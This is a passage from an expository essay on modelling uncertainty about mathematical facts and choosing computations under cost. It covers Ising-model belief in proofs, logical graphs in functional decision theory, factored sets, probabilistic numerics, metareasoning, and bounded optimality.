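The normalising constant Z is also hard to compute. It is a sum with one term for every world, and one relation between pairs drawn from 100 objects gives 10,000 atomic claims and 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ worlds. When the weights are infinite, finding Z amounts to counting the worlds that satisfy all the formulas, which is the #P-hard problem behind exact inference in Bayesian networks.

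### Belief networks over proofs

Viteri and DeDeo (2020) tried a related model on real mathematics in *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths*, later retitled *Epistemic Phase Transitions in Mathematical Proofs*. They started from a puzzle of David Hume's. If each step of a proof has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, a proof with more than about 700 steps is more likely than not to contain an error. Yet mathematicians are often almost certain of theorems with long proofs.

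Viteri and DeDeo explain this by describing proofs as networks, in which several lines of argument support the same claim. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of error. A single chain of 20 steps fails about 18% of the time, but the chance that two independent chains of 10 steps both fail is less than 1%. Viteri and DeDeo also allow support to flow from a claim back to its premises, which they call abduction. A proof that 1+1=2 therefore gives a reader more confidence in the axioms as well as in the result.

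They analysed 48 proofs from Coq, a system in which a computer checks each step, including proofs of the four colour theorem and Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. They merged equivalent claims to turn each proof into a directed acyclic graph, and usually stopped expanding the graph once it had more than 10,000 nodes. They added four human texts: Euclid's *Geometry*, Apollonius's *Conics*, Spinoza's *Ethics* and Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The basic model of belief is the Ising model from physics:

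$$P(t)\propto\exp\Big(\beta\sum_{i,j}J_{ij}\,t_i\,t_j\Big)$$

J_ij is non-zero when one claim cites the other, and t_i is the truth value of claim i. With true as +1 and false as −1, an assignment of truth values is more probable when linked claims agree, and β sets the strength of the link. The model is equivalent to a Markov logic network with the formula "i if and only if j" for every link. Viteri and DeDeo relate β to an error rate per step, ε = 1/(1 + e^{2β}), so an error rate of 1% corresponds to a β of about 2.3.

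Viteri and DeDeo simulated a reader who repeatedly reconsiders each claim based on its neighbours, starting from a 75% inclination to believe. The degree of belief in a claim is the fraction of the time the reader accepts it. As the error rate falls past very roughly 10%, belief jumps from uncertainty to near certainty. With a 1% error rate, average belief in the final theorem was above 0.999 for 21 of the 48 Coq proofs and above 0.93 for all of them. A single chain of 10,000 steps with the same error rate would have a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁴ of being sound. The results for Wiles's proof and Spinoza's *Ethics* were lower, at 0.94 and 0.91. They suggest that Wiles, writing for human readers, did not cite shared lemmas every time he relied on them, which left fewer paths between claims.

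Stronger links did not always increase belief in the proof. When Viteri and DeDeo held deductive strength fixed and kept raising abductive strength, belief eventually fell, because doubts about the conclusion spread down to the axioms, which could no longer counteract them.

This is a plausible account of how people come to feel certain, but it does not show that their certainty is justified. Viteri and DeDeo say that a faulty proof might produce the same explosive growth in belief, and that testing this would take a collection of invalid proofs. The formula makes the problem worse. Reversing the truth value of every claim leaves each product t_i t_j unchanged, so "all true" and "all false" are equally probable. The links make the claims agree with one another, but in the simulations they agree on "true" mostly because of the initial 75% inclination. The model also needs a finished proof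 to supply the graph, so it cannot assign a credence to a conjecture that nobody has yet proved.

### Which way the arrows point

Causal reasoning about decisions requires arrows between variables, though putting weights on formulas does not. Judea Pearl's *do* operator sets a variable to a chosen value, removes the arrows into it, and recomputes only the variables downstream. Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory applies this operation to a node for the output of the agent's own decision procedure, so its recommendations depend on which other mathematical facts are downstream of that node.

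Drescher found a case where the obvious answer goes wrong. An agent faces two transparent boxes, a small one that holds $1,000 and a large one that may hold $1 million. A predictor uses a flawless simulation, D, to determine whether the agent would take only the large box on seeing the million. A separate program, E, checks whether a remote digit of π is 0, to which the agent assigns a probability of 0.1. The predictor puts the million in the large box if exactly one of these is true: D shows the agent taking only the large box, or the digit is 0. The agent sees the million.

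Yudkowsky had told Drescher that one computation depends on another if supposing an output for the second allows new inferences about the first. By that definition, the digit of π depends on the agent's choice. Given that the large box is full, taking one box implies that the digit is not 0, and taking both implies that it is 0. The large box holds $1,000,000 either way, so taking both looks better by $1,000. But an agent that reasons like this will find the large box empty nine times out of ten. Before looking, an agent disposed to take one box can expect about $900,000, compared with about $101,000 for an agent disposed to take both.

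The correct graph has arrows from D and E to the contents of the box, and none between D and E. Logic alone does not determine the directions of the arrows. Once the agent knows that exactly one of D and E is true, the truth value of either determines that of the other. As Yudkowsky says in the exchange, classical logic has no preferred form among "not A implies B", "not B implies A" and "A or B".

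One of the two solutions Yudkowsky considered was a complete graph of mathematics that shows which facts make which others true. Drescher asked what would prevent such a graph from containing loops, and whether mathematical causation was a coherent idea. Loops are certainly a problem if the arrows mean implication, because every theorem follows from any statement, so any two theorems imply each other. Yudkowsky raised a similar difficulty. Mathematicians believed that the Taniyama conjecture implied Fermat's Last Theorem before they knew whether the conjecture was true, and they do not treat that implication like "2=1 implies Fermat's Last Theorem", although both are valid.

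Yudkowsky preferred the other solution, which treats mathematical facts learned by observation differently from those learned by reasoning. The agent learns about D and E by looking at a box, so the box belongs downstream of both. Drescher doubted that the distinction could be maintained. Someone who reads a theorem prover's output has observed a computer, but has surely also learned a mathematical fact by reasoning. Yudkowsky then proposed a symmetric network of logical inferences with a directed physical graph built on top of it. This gives the right answer in Drescher's case, but only with a special rule about which knowledge goes in which part. Yudkowsky conceded that he could only hope the rule was a special case of something more elegant.

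The problem was still there when Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, set out a successor theory. They wanted an operator that would give, for instance, the probability that the Riemann hypothesis would be true if the twin prime conjecture were false, at a time when both were open. They could not define one, and required a graph G instead:

$$\mathrm{FDT}(P,G,x)=\operatorname*{argmax}_{a}\;E\big[V\mid do(\mathrm{FDT}(P,G,x)=a)\big]$$

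P is the agent's probability distribution, x is what it has observed, and V is the value of the outcome. G has to specify how changing any logical variable would affect all the others. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in their defence that causal decision theory also takes its graph as given. But they acknowledge that Pearl explained how to discover causal graphs from observation and experiment, and that nobody has done the same for logical graphs. They call this perhaps the largest open problem in their theory.

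The philosopher William MacAskill argued in 2019 that there may be no fact of the matter about which function a physical system computes. One of his examples is a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one would not. Some defenders of the theory reply that the foreign calculator works out the ordinary sum and then reverses the sign, so it depends on the ordinary sum. One could equally say that the ordinary calculator works out the foreign answer and reverses its sign. Others reply that the direction of dependence is irrelevant and that it only matters that the two outputs vary together. That is enough to predict one output from the other, but the *do* operator cannot work without a direction.

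### Deterministic nodes and independence

With ordinary causal graphs, a modeller can often work out the direction of arrows from data by finding which variables are independent of each other. The standard way to read independence from a graph is d-separation. Two variables are d-separated by a set Z if Z blocks every path between them. A node in Z blocks any path through it unless two arrows on the path point into it. A node that two arrows on the path do point into blocks the path unless that node or one of its descendants is in Z.

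Dan Geiger, Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl developed the theory of d-separation in a series of conference papers in the late 1980s, which reappeared online in 2013. Their main result is that the d-separation test is sound and complete. If a graph d-separates two variables, they are independent in every distribution that fits the graph, and if it does not, they are dependent in at least one such distribution. *d-Separation* (2013) turns this result into algorithms, and *On the Logic of Causal Models* (2013) concludes that no other test could find more independences from the same graph.

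Deterministic nodes change this, because the modeller knows more than the arrows show. *Causal Networks* (2013) describes an extension called ID-separation, which also counts a path as blocked if Z determines some node on it. *A Graph-Based Inference Method for Conditional Independence* (2013) gives a procedure for a similar test, D-separation. For each deterministic node outside Z, the procedure replaces the arrows out of the node with arrows from its parents to its children, then checks for separation as usual.

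These extensions use the fact that a node is a function of its parents, but not which function it is. This matters even for the two calculators. If both are perfectly reliable, O_P, O_M and O_N are always equal. Someone who has seen the Mongolian screen then learns nothing more about the product from the Neptunian one, so O_P and O_N are independent given O_M. Neither test finds this independence, because the graph has an arrow directly from O_P to O_N, and the arrow between O_P and O_M points towards O_M, so the tests don't treat O_M as determining O_P. A graph with either screen in the middle, in place of the product, would fit the probabilities equally well.

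*Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) proves that for some distributions, no graph gives the right independences under d-separation. Let X be a list of measurements, Y their mean, and Z the mean plus some independent noise. Then Z is independent of X given Y, and independent of Y given X. Any graph whose d-separations included both independences would also separate Z from X and Y together, but Z is not independent of them. Garrabrant and colleagues add that D-separation does not cover this case. This seems too strong, since X determines Y and the extended tests do find both independences. The calculators are a better example of what those tests miss.

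The alternative is to do without arrows. Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, observes that Pearl's methods lack tools for inferring the order of variables that are largely functions of one another, unless one can intervene on them. Nobody can intervene on a mathematical fact such as the product of 678 and 987. Garrabrant instead represents the set of possible outcomes as a product of independent factors, so that choosing one value for each factor picks out exactly one outcome. A variable's history is the smallest set of factors that determines its value, and two variables are independent if their histories share no factors.

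When the tens and units digits of a two-digit number are chosen independently, the digits are the factors. The number's history contains both digits, while the history of "the number is even" contains only the units digit. So evenness is independent of the tens digit, but a graph with arrows from the number to evenness and to the tens digit would not show this.

A variable's history can grow when the reasoner learns something. If two coins are tossed independently, the first coin's history contains only that coin. Once the reasoner learns that the coins landed the same way, the first coin's history contains both coins, because the second now carries information about the first. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, under this definition, two variables have disjoint histories given each value of a third exactly when they are independent given the third in every distribution that keeps the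 factors independent. This extends the d-separation theorem to all functions of the variables, as long as the set of outcomes is finite.

Factored sets also provide a kind of direction, because one variable comes before another if its history is part of the other's. Suppose each calculator occasionally makes an error, independently of the other. The factors are then the product and the two calculators' errors. The product's history contains only the product, while each screen's history also contains that calculator's error, so the product comes before both screens. If the calculators never make errors, all three histories are the same, so none of the variables comes before another.

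This improves the treatment of functions of uncertain quantities, but it doesn't make a mathematical fact uncertain. If arithmetic holds in every outcome in the set, 678 × 987 is constant, its history is empty, and it is independent of everything. To treat the product as a factor, the modeller has to include outcomes in which it equals a wrong value, such as 669168. Yudkowsky's latent node involves the same step, and factored sets give no more guidance than he does about how probable those impossible outcomes should be.

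### Networks that tolerate inconsistency

An observer who knows that 8 × 7 ends in 6 but still gives 669168 a credence of 1/2 has inconsistent beliefs. A Bayesian network cannot represent this inconsistency directly, because it defines a single distribution. *Probabilistic Dependency Graphs* (Oliver Richardson and Halpern, 2020) describes graphs that can hold several conflicting probability tables for the same variable. A scoring function measures how badly any candidate distribution fits the tables as a whole.

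Suppose one table gives 669186 a probability of 0.5 and another, equally trusted, gives it 0.9. One of the scores adds up the candidate's relative entropies from the two tables. It is lowest at 0.75, where it is about 0.22, and this minimum measures how inconsistent the tables are. A reasoner could use it to notice that something needs more thought. But the score does not show which table is wrong, and 0.75 is only a compromise between the two numbers that the modeller supplied. *Inference for Probabilistic Dependency Graphs* (2023) shows that even approximating the inconsistency of a graph is #P-hard.

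The AI researcher Richard Ngo builds on these graphs in *agents as webs of beliefs*. He suggests that an agent's beliefs are usually consistent with nearby beliefs but not with all of its beliefs, so a single probability distribution is the wrong model. He names two frameworks that can handle such inconsistency. Dependency graphs focus on empirical inconsistency, and logical induction focuses on logical inconsistency. He objects that both have exactly two layers, one for beliefs and one for constraints on them, whereas people form concepts out of other concepts. A commenter replied that the betting strategies in logical induction can already reason about statements about logical inductors, and Ngo agreed that such structure might emerge without anyone adding it.

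Belief webs are still an informal idea. Ngo has not yet given a rule for calculating or updating a credence, and his main difficulty is explaining what makes a statement true or false when its concepts are only more or less useful.

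## Treating a computation as an observation that has a cost

The calculator network already shows how to learn from a finished computation by treating the number on the screen as evidence about the product. Metareasoning, the study of how to decide what to think about, builds on this step to work out which computations are worth running. Probabilistic numerics builds on it to put error bars on the results of numerical methods. In both fields, the unknown answer is a hidden variable, a computation is an action that returns evidence about it, and the modeller supplies the prior.

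Suppose a safe act pays 0.5, and a risky act pays 1 if a certain program's output is even and 0 otherwise. An agent with a credence of 1/2 in "even" expects 0.5 from either act. If it runs the program first, half the time it will see an even number and collect 1, and otherwise it will take the safe 0.5. That averages 0.75, so running the program is worth 0.25 less its cost. For a credence of p in "even", the same reasoning gives

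$$\mathrm{VOC}=\tfrac12\min(p,\,1-p)-\text{cost}$$

At p = 0.9 this equals 0.05 minus the cost. For a logically omniscient agent, p is 0 or 1, so this equals zero minus the cost.

A computation can be worth running even if it does not settle the question. A quick check that is right 80% of the time is worth 0.15 before costs, because the agent takes the risky act after a report of "even", when its credence in "even" is 0.8, and the safe act after a report of "odd". If the check costs 0.01 and the program costs 0.15, the check has the higher net value, 0.14 compared with 0.10. Running the program after the check would add only 0.10 before costs, which is less than the program's cost.

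### From the value of information to the value of computation

Ronald Howard set out a theory of the value of information in 1966. Hay, Russell and colleagues credit J. E. Matheson with extending it to computation two years later (*Selecting Computations*, 2012). I. J. Good independently proposed the same idea in 1968 as a way to control search in chess. He later used the term "Type II rationality" for agents that choose optimally what to compute before they act.

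Horvitz (1987, online 2013), in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, applied this idea to influence diagrams. An ordinary diagram for a medical diagnosis has nodes for the disease, the symptoms, the decision and its value. Horvitz added nodes for the costs of computing and a second decision node for how to reason about the case. The aim is to maximise a computation's "comprehensive value", which combines the value of what it reveals about the patient with the cost of the delay.

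His example is a patient in intensive care with breathing trouble. A system can estimate the probability that the patient has a certain condition by random simulation, and the estimate becomes more precise the longer the simulation runs. Delay multiplies the value of the answer by a factor that falls from 1 towards 0. For instance, if the answer were worth 1 − e^(−t) after t minutes before accounting for delay, and the delay factor were e^(−t/2), the best time to stop would be after ln 3 (about 1.1) minutes. With a delay factor of e^(−2t), the best time would be after about 0.4 minutes.

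Urgency can also change which method is best. Horvitz compares simulation with a method that analyses the most important parts of the model first. The second method improves faster early on but gains less in the long run, so simulation is better when there is time and the second method is better when the patient's oxygen drops. In a worse emergency, a stored rule that needs almost no computation is better than both. The comparison uses hypothetical curves, but it shows that the modeller has to know how good each method's answers are likely to be after a given amount of time.

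Around 1990, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated choosing computations as a sequential decision problem and applied this approach to search in the game of Othello. They defined the value of a computation by assuming that the agent continues optimally afterward, and they subtracted the cost of that computation and any that follow. This value is hard to calculate because a computation may help only by making later computations useful. They therefore approximated it by assuming that each computation would be the last.

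### The metalevel decision process

Hay and colleagues gave the problem a general form, called a metalevel probability model. The model consists of random variables U₁, …, U_k for the utilities of the k available acts, and a countable set of computations. Each computation is also a random variable, whose value is its result. The joint distribution determines how each result would change the probabilities of the utilities.

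Adding a cost c per computation produces a Markov decision process, the fully observed relative of a POMDP:

- A state s is the list of results so far, ⟨e₁, …, eₙ⟩, and the process starts with an empty list.
- In each state the agent either runs another computation E or stops.
- Running E costs c and adds the result e to the list with probability P(E = e | e₁, …, eₙ).
- Stopping pays max_i μ_i(s), where μ_i(s) = E[U_i | e₁, …, eₙ] is the expected utility of act i given the results.

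Unlike the clock in an ordinary POMDP, this one advances only when the agent thinks, and the single act in the outside world comes at the end. If N is the number of computations that a policy π runs before it stops, the policy's value is

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[-cN+\max_i\mu_i(S_N)\;\Big|\;S_0=s\Big]$$

An optimal policy runs a limited number of computations on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[N\mid s]\le\frac1c\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i U_i\mid s\big]-\max_i\mu_i(s)\Big)$$

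The expression in brackets is the value of perfect information, since computing can't improve the decision more than knowing every utility would. In the example with the even output, this value is 0.25, so if each computation costs 0.01, the agent should expect to run at most 25 computations.

A particular run can nevertheless go on for much longer. Suppose one act succeeds with probability 1/2, and the other with probability either 1/3 or 2/3, each equally likely. Each simulation of the second act costs 0.007. The optimal policy is to keep simulating until the numbers of successes and failures differ by two. One success and one failure return the agent to its initial beliefs, and this happens in 4/9 of pairs of simulations. (Hay and colleagues give 1/3, but 2 × 2/3 × 1/3 is 4/9.) The number of simulations therefore has no upper limit, and their total cost can exceed what the decision was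 worth.

The one-step policy of Russell and Wefald tends to stop too early. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.3 that the program's output is even, and can run checks that are each right 70% of the time, with independent errors. One favourable check raises the credence to 0.5, where the risky act is only as good as the safe one. A single check therefore has no value, and the one-step policy stops. Two favourable checks, which happen 21% of the time, raise the credence to 0.7, where the risky act is better by 0.2. A plan to run one check, and a second only if the first is favourable, is therefore worth 0.042 minus the cost of an average of 1.42 checks.

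Two theorems connect this shortcut to the optimal policy. If the one-step policy runs a computation in a state, the optimal policy also runs one there. If the one-step policy stops in every state in a set and in every state reachable from that set, so does the optimal policy. Hay and colleagues use the second theorem to limit how many simulations the optimal policy runs when one act has a known success rate and the other act's success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The limit is 1/(4c) − 3 simulations, or 247 if c = 0.001.

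### Simulations are not bets

By 2012 the leading programs for the board game Go chose which moves to simulate with a method called UCT. It comes from the theory of bandit problems, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines and each pull wins or loses money. Hay and colleagues object that simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one, so UCT too rarely simulates moves that look weak. It also has no rule for when to stop simulating and play.

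The mathematics also differs from that of the classic bandit problem, where one can give each machine a score that depends only on its own history and always play the machine with the highest score. No such score exists for computations in general. Suppose act 1 is worth either −1.5 or 1.5, act 2 is worth either 0.25 or 1.75, the two values of each act are equally likely, and examining an act to learn its value costs 0.2. If these are the only options, examining act 1 first has a net value of 0.05, and examining act 2 first has a net value of about 0.01. Adding a third act known to be worth exactly 1, which is no more than act 2's average, reverses the order. Examining act 2 first is then worth 0.20, and examining act 1 first is worth about 0.14.

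Hay and colleagues proposed a "blinkered" policy, which looks any number of computations ahead but only at computations about one act at a time. It applies when each computation gives information about a single act. In tests with 25 acts, its average loss, including both bad choices and computing costs, was lower than that of every alternative they tried.

A Go program has no ready-made prior over the value of its moves, so for the Go experiments they replaced the prior with a worst-case bound. Let X̄_α be the highest average result of any move so far, and X̄_i the average for another move i after n_i simulations. The value of N more simulations of move i is at most

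$$\frac{2N(1-\bar X_\alpha)}{n_i}\exp\!\big(-1.37\,(\bar X_\alpha-\bar X_i)^2\,n_i\big)$$

The bound shrinks quickly as evidence builds up that move i is worse. A modified version of Pachi, a strong Go program, used this rule to choose among its immediate moves and kept UCT for positions further ahead. It also stopped early when more simulation seemed to have little value, and saved the unused simulations for later moves. On a 9×9 board, with 1,000 repetitions for each setting, its best result against the UCT version was winning 64% of games, with 10,000 simulations per move. With far fewer simulations, stopping early led to bad moves, and with more, the saved simulations mattered less.

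These results are good evidence that estimating the value of a computation, even crudely, makes better use of a computer. They are weaker evidence about logical uncertainty. The true value of a Go position follows from the rules, but the program computed only averages over simulated games, not a credence about that value.

### Learning what to compute

Solving a metalevel decision process exactly is usually too slow. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to select computations*, start from the observation that a computation's value should lie between two easier quantities. It is at least the value of running that computation and then stopping, and at most the value of perfect information. Their method, Bayesian metalevel policy search, estimates it as a weighted mixture:

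$$\widehat{\mathrm{VOC}}=w_1\,\mathrm{VOI}_1+w_2\,\mathrm{VPI}+w_3\,\mathrm{VPI}_{\mathrm{sub}}-w_4\,\text{cost}$$

VOI₁ is the value of one computation's result, VPI is the value of knowing everything, and VPI_sub is the value of knowing everything relevant to that computation. The first three weights add up to 1. The method learns the weights by trying different values on many practice problems and keeping those that work best.

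The first test problem was deciding when to stop deliberating. An agent could draw up to 29 noisy pieces of evidence before predicting which of two outcomes would occur, winning 1 if right and losing 1 if wrong. The learned policy came within 5.2% of the optimal score at every cost level and beat the one-step policy by 20% on average. The second was choosing among two to five options, using simulations like those of Hay and colleagues. The third was planning a route through a branching tree of unknown rewards, where each computation revealed one reward. Average scores, net of computing costs, were as follows.

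| Policy | Choosing among options | Planning a route |
|---|---|---|
| Learned weights | 0.654 | 0.392 |
| Blinkered | 0.656 | 0.368 |
| One step ahead | 0.60 | 0.307 |
| Always compute as much as possible | 0.20 | −1.740 |

The optimal score in the second problem was 0.660. In the third, Callaway and colleagues could calculate the optimal policy only for the two smallest tree sizes, where the learned policy achieved 98.4% of the optimal score. In all three problems, the prior in the agent's model matched the process that generated the problems. The tests therefore measure how well an agent can schedule its computations when its prior is right, but provide little information about how to get such a prior.

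### Error bars for an integral

Numerical analysts face that question too. An integral's value is as fixed as a digit of π, because it follows from the function's formula, but a computer usually estimates it from the function's values at a few points. In *Probabilistic Numerics and Uncertainty in Computations*, Hennig, Osborne and Girolami (2015) use probability to describe the uncertainty that remains about the integral's value, as Yudkowsky did for the product.

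Oates and Sullivan (2019), in *A Modern Retrospective on Probabilistic Numerics*, trace the idea to Henri Poincaré, who in 1896 put a probability distribution on an unknown function to estimate its values between known points. In 1947 John von Neumann and Herman Goldstine described rounding errors as strictly determined but so complicated that "we best treat them as random variables". Around 1960 the Soviet mathematician Al'bert Sul'din showed that a familiar numerical method is the best on average if the function behaves like Brownian motion, the random path of a particle in a fluid.

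The method is the trapezoid rule, which joins the known points with straight lines and adds up the area underneath. The argument connecting it to Brownian motion has four steps.

1. In Brownian motion, changes over separate intervals are independent and normally distributed, with a variance equal to the interval's length.
2. Given the values at two neighbouring points a distance h apart, the expected path between them is a straight line. The expected area under it is a trapezoid.
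3. At a distance s from the left-hand point, the path's variance around that line is s(h − s)/h. Taking account of how nearby deviations go together, the variance of the area is h³/12.
4. Given the values at the points, the stretches between them are independent, so their expected areas and variances add up.

If the points are t₁, …, t_J and h_j is the distance from t_j to the next point, the integral of u therefore has the distribution

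$$\mathcal N\!\left(\sum_{j}\frac{h_j}{2}\big(u(t_j)+u(t_{j+1})\big),\;\frac1{12}\sum_j h_j^3\right)$$

Sul'din was interested in the estimate. Mike Larkin went further and treated the whole distribution as the output of the computation, which is now the defining feature of a probabilistic numerical method.

The same prior can also determine where to evaluate the function, which is a value-of-computation problem. The variance of the integral depends on where the function is evaluated but not on the values found there, so the best points can be worked out in advance. For a function on the interval from 0 to 1 that starts at 0, the best single evaluation is at 2/3, which reduces the variance from 1/3 to 1/27.

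But the error bars may be badly wrong. Take u(t) = t² on the interval from 0 to 1, whose integral is 1/3. With ten equal steps, the trapezoid rule gives 0.335, an error of about 0.0017, but the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.029, which is 17 times as large. With 100 steps the ratio rises to 173, because the error shrinks with the square of the number of steps and the standard deviation only in proportion to it. Scaling down the Brownian motion would narrow the error bars without changing the estimate, but no fixed scale would make them shrink at the right rate. The mismatch arises because a parabola is much smoother than the Brownian motion used as the prior.

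Hennig and colleagues demonstrate this with exp(−sin²(3x) − x²), which a computer can evaluate in nanoseconds. A prior that assumes smoothness gives a faster and better-calibrated estimate for this function. When they instead draw the function from a rough prior, the smooth prior is badly overconfident. Neither prior is right for every function, and choosing between them takes more computation or some knowledge of the function.

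### Joining numerical methods in a graph

Real calculations chain many methods together, so the uncertainty from one has to pass to the next. *Bayesian Probabilistic Numerical Methods* (Cockayne, Oates and colleagues, 2017) works out when this is legitimate. Let x be the unknown object, such as a function, with prior μ. The computer calculates A(x) = a, such as the function's values at certain points, and the goal is to infer Q(x), such as its integral. A method is Bayesian if it outputs the distribution of Q(x) obtained by conditioning μ on A(x) = a. This conditioning has to be defined carefully, because a continuous prior usually gives any exact list of values a probability of zero, and the usual form of Bayes' theorem cannot condition on such an event.

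A pipeline is a directed acyclic graph in which the outputs of some methods are the inputs of others. Suppose one computer integrates a function from 0 to 1/2, another integrates it from 1/2 to 1, and a third adds the results. Each of the first two uses only the function's values in its own half, including the shared value at 1/2. Adding their distributions as if they were independent gives the right answer under the Brownian prior, because the two halves of the path are independent once the value at 1/2 is known.

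With a smoother prior, the pipeline fails even if each computer handles its own half correctly. A smooth function that is rising steeply just before 1/2 will probably keep rising just after it, so values in the left half are evidence about the integral over the right half. The second computer never receives that evidence. For a prior that makes the function's slope a Brownian motion, both computers would also need the slope at 1/2.

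The general condition resembles the Markov condition for Bayesian networks. Number the quantities in the graph so that parents come before children, and let π(j) be the parents of quantity Y_j. Each quantity that a method computes must satisfy

$$Y_j\perp Y_{\{1,\dots,j-1\}\setminus\pi(j)}\;\big|\;Y_{\pi(j)}$$

Under the prior, once a method's inputs are known, earlier quantities in the graph must give no further information about its output. The initial inputs need not be independent of one another. Cockayne and colleagues call a prior with this property "coherent" for the pipeline, which is a separate requirement from obeying the laws of probability. They prove that if the prior is coherent in this sense and every method is Bayesian, the output of the whole pipeline is also Bayesian.

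Their industrial example monitors the contents of a hydrocyclone, a machine that separates materials by spinning them. Electrodes on the outside measure voltages, and a computer infers what is inside by solving an equation at each time step. The pipeline carries the uncertainty from solving each equation forward to the next time step. But it omits the error in the sampling method that does the updating, so it is Bayesian only if one ignores that error.

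### What the prior leaves out

Both approaches do well on two of the three tests, because they allow intermediate credences about logical facts and Bayes' theorem determines how the result of a computation should change those credences. They do less well on the third, because they determine what a credence should be only after the modeller has chosen a prior.

When a problem belongs to a large family, there is a reasonable way to choose a prior, and a credence has a clear meaning as a frequency within the family. A company that solves thousands of similar equations can check how often the true answers fall inside its error bars and adjust the prior to match. Numerical analysts already study a method's average error over a population of problems. Oates and Sullivan report a 1985 result by Joseph Kadane and Grzegorz Wasilkowski that the methods with the lowest average error are the same as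 the best Bayesian estimates when that population serves as the prior.

For a one-off problem, the prior can affect the answer in ways that are hard to justify. Cockayne and colleagues tried an equation with two known solutions, one with a positive initial slope and one with a negative initial slope. As they added more information from the equation, the probability settled on the solution with the positive slope, although both solve the equation equally well. They suspect this was partly due to details of the prior, such as where they cut off an infinite series. When they added the information that the initial slope was not positive, the probability moved to the other solution.

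The prior must also ignore some of what the agent knows. Suppose the last line of the program in the opening example doubles its result. Then the output is certainly even, and anyone reading the program would notice that a credence of 1/2 in its being even is a mistake. A modeller can correct the prior for that line, but the other lines also have implications, and a prior that accounted for all of them would already assign probability 1 to the correct answer. Hennig and colleagues suggest that a computer could choose a better prior by reading a function's source code to find out, for example, how many times the function is differentiable. This would help, but reading the code is another computation, and the prior for the integral does not determine how much of that computation to do.

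Each model also covers only the questions that its designer put into it. Substituting u = t² shows that the integral of 2t³ from 0 to 1 equals the integral of u from 0 to 1, and both are 1/2. With values at 0, 1/2 and 1, the trapezoid rule estimates the first at 0.625 and the second at 0.5. Separate Brownian priors for the two functions do not represent the fact that their integrals are equal. Good's weakened axiom permits this kind of discrepancy. Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish their project from probabilistic numerics, which answers particular numerical questions, because they want probabilities for every sentence of a formal language.

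### The regress of thinking about thinking

Choosing a computation is itself a computation. If the choice takes time, the agent should consider whether choosing carefully is worth that time, but deciding this takes time too. Horvitz warned in a footnote of an "infinite analytical regress" unless experience or rules of thumb limit the effort spent on metareasoning.

In Hay and colleagues' case with one known and one unknown success rate, the optimal policy runs at most about 1/(4c) simulations, where c is the cost of each simulation, but the time needed to compute the policy grows as 1/c². At c = 0.001, planning takes on the order of a million steps to schedule no more than 247 simulations, and the model assigns no cost to those steps. Hay and colleagues therefore recommend such planning when each simulation is expensive or the decision is critical.

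One reply is to include the time spent on metareasoning and check whether it still improves decisions. Callaway and colleagues did this for an emergency manager who has 24 hours to decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. The penalty is 1 for evacuating a city and 20 for failing to evacuate one that is badly hit. Their program took a few milliseconds to choose each weather simulation, but they counted this as 3.6 seconds. If each simulation takes four hours, this leaves time for five simulations instead of six. The program still made better decisions than a manager who divided simulations evenly among the cities, with either 10 or 30 cities and across the range of simulation times they tried. Hennig and colleagues measured actual running time when they estimated a 19-dimensional integral from astronomy. A method that chose its own evaluation points was much faster than random sampling,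 even including the time it spent choosing them.

These are good replies to the claim that metareasoning is never worth the time it takes, but they do not make the agent optimal by its own standard. The tornado program had learned its weights beforehand, and the 24 hours did not include that training. This is fair if the same weights are used in many emergencies, but someone still had to decide how much training to do. The program also had an exact model of its own computations, which Callaway and colleagues list as a limitation. Another reply, the idea behind bounded optimality, is to let a designer choose the agent's whole program, including its metareasoning, so that the agent need not justify each computation.

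Language models have made the problem practical, because many now write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and every extra step takes time and costs money. *Intelligence Under Time Constraints* (2026) traces current methods to Russell and Wefald, and considers how to allocate computation while the question is still changing. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) arrives at the same ideas through psychology, where researchers use metalevel decision processes to model how people plan.

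*MetaCtrl* (2026) treats overthinking as a failure of metareasoning, in which the model continues after further reasoning has stopped being worth the computation. It adds a separate controller that reassesses the value of continuing as the reasoning unfolds. In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) train a model to handle several problems within a fixed budget of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The model first learns to predict how much reasoning each problem will need and whether it is worth attempting, and reinforcement learning then improves how it uses the budget. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) concludes that reasoning models fail to ration their computation across questions. One symptom is that models respond only weakly to how many points each question is worth, a finding that *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*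 (2026) attributes to Fan and colleagues.

In these systems, estimates learned from many earlier problems replace a prior written by hand. This removes some of the modeller's work, but the estimates are reliable only if new problems resemble the old ones. They also concern how much reasoning to do, and a model can predict that a problem will take 5,000 tokens without having a sensible credence about the answer. Most of this work also assumes that computation improves the output of a fixed model, a restriction that *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* points out. That paper studies a costly action that makes a new family of hypotheses available, which is closer to a mathematician thinking of an approach that nobody had considered.

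*Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) describes an AI agent that explicitly chooses what to compute. With three leading models on four benchmarks, the agent did better than direct control in every matched comparison at the main budget levels, and it often kept improving where direct control levelled off. Its judgments of its own work were also more reliable than the confidence of the processes doing the work. But as runs get longer, deciding what to do next "becomes work in its own right", so the agent must use part of its budget to decide.

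## Choosing the best program under a resource limit

A designer can avoid the regress of thinking about thinking by comparing whole programs and installing the one that performs best on the available machine. The program does not need credences about mathematics. If it bets well on digits of π, it does not matter whether it calculates with a credence of 1/10 or follows a stored rule.

In 1995, Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, turned this idea into a definition. They called the property bounded optimality, a term that Horvitz had used in 1987. Let M be a machine, L_M the finite set of programs it can run, and p(E) the probability that the program will have to work in environment E. V(l, M, E) is the utility of what happens when program l runs on M in E. A bounded-optimal program is

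$$l_{\mathrm{opt}}=\operatorname*{argmax}_{l\in L_M}\sum_{E}p(E)\,V(l,M,E)$$

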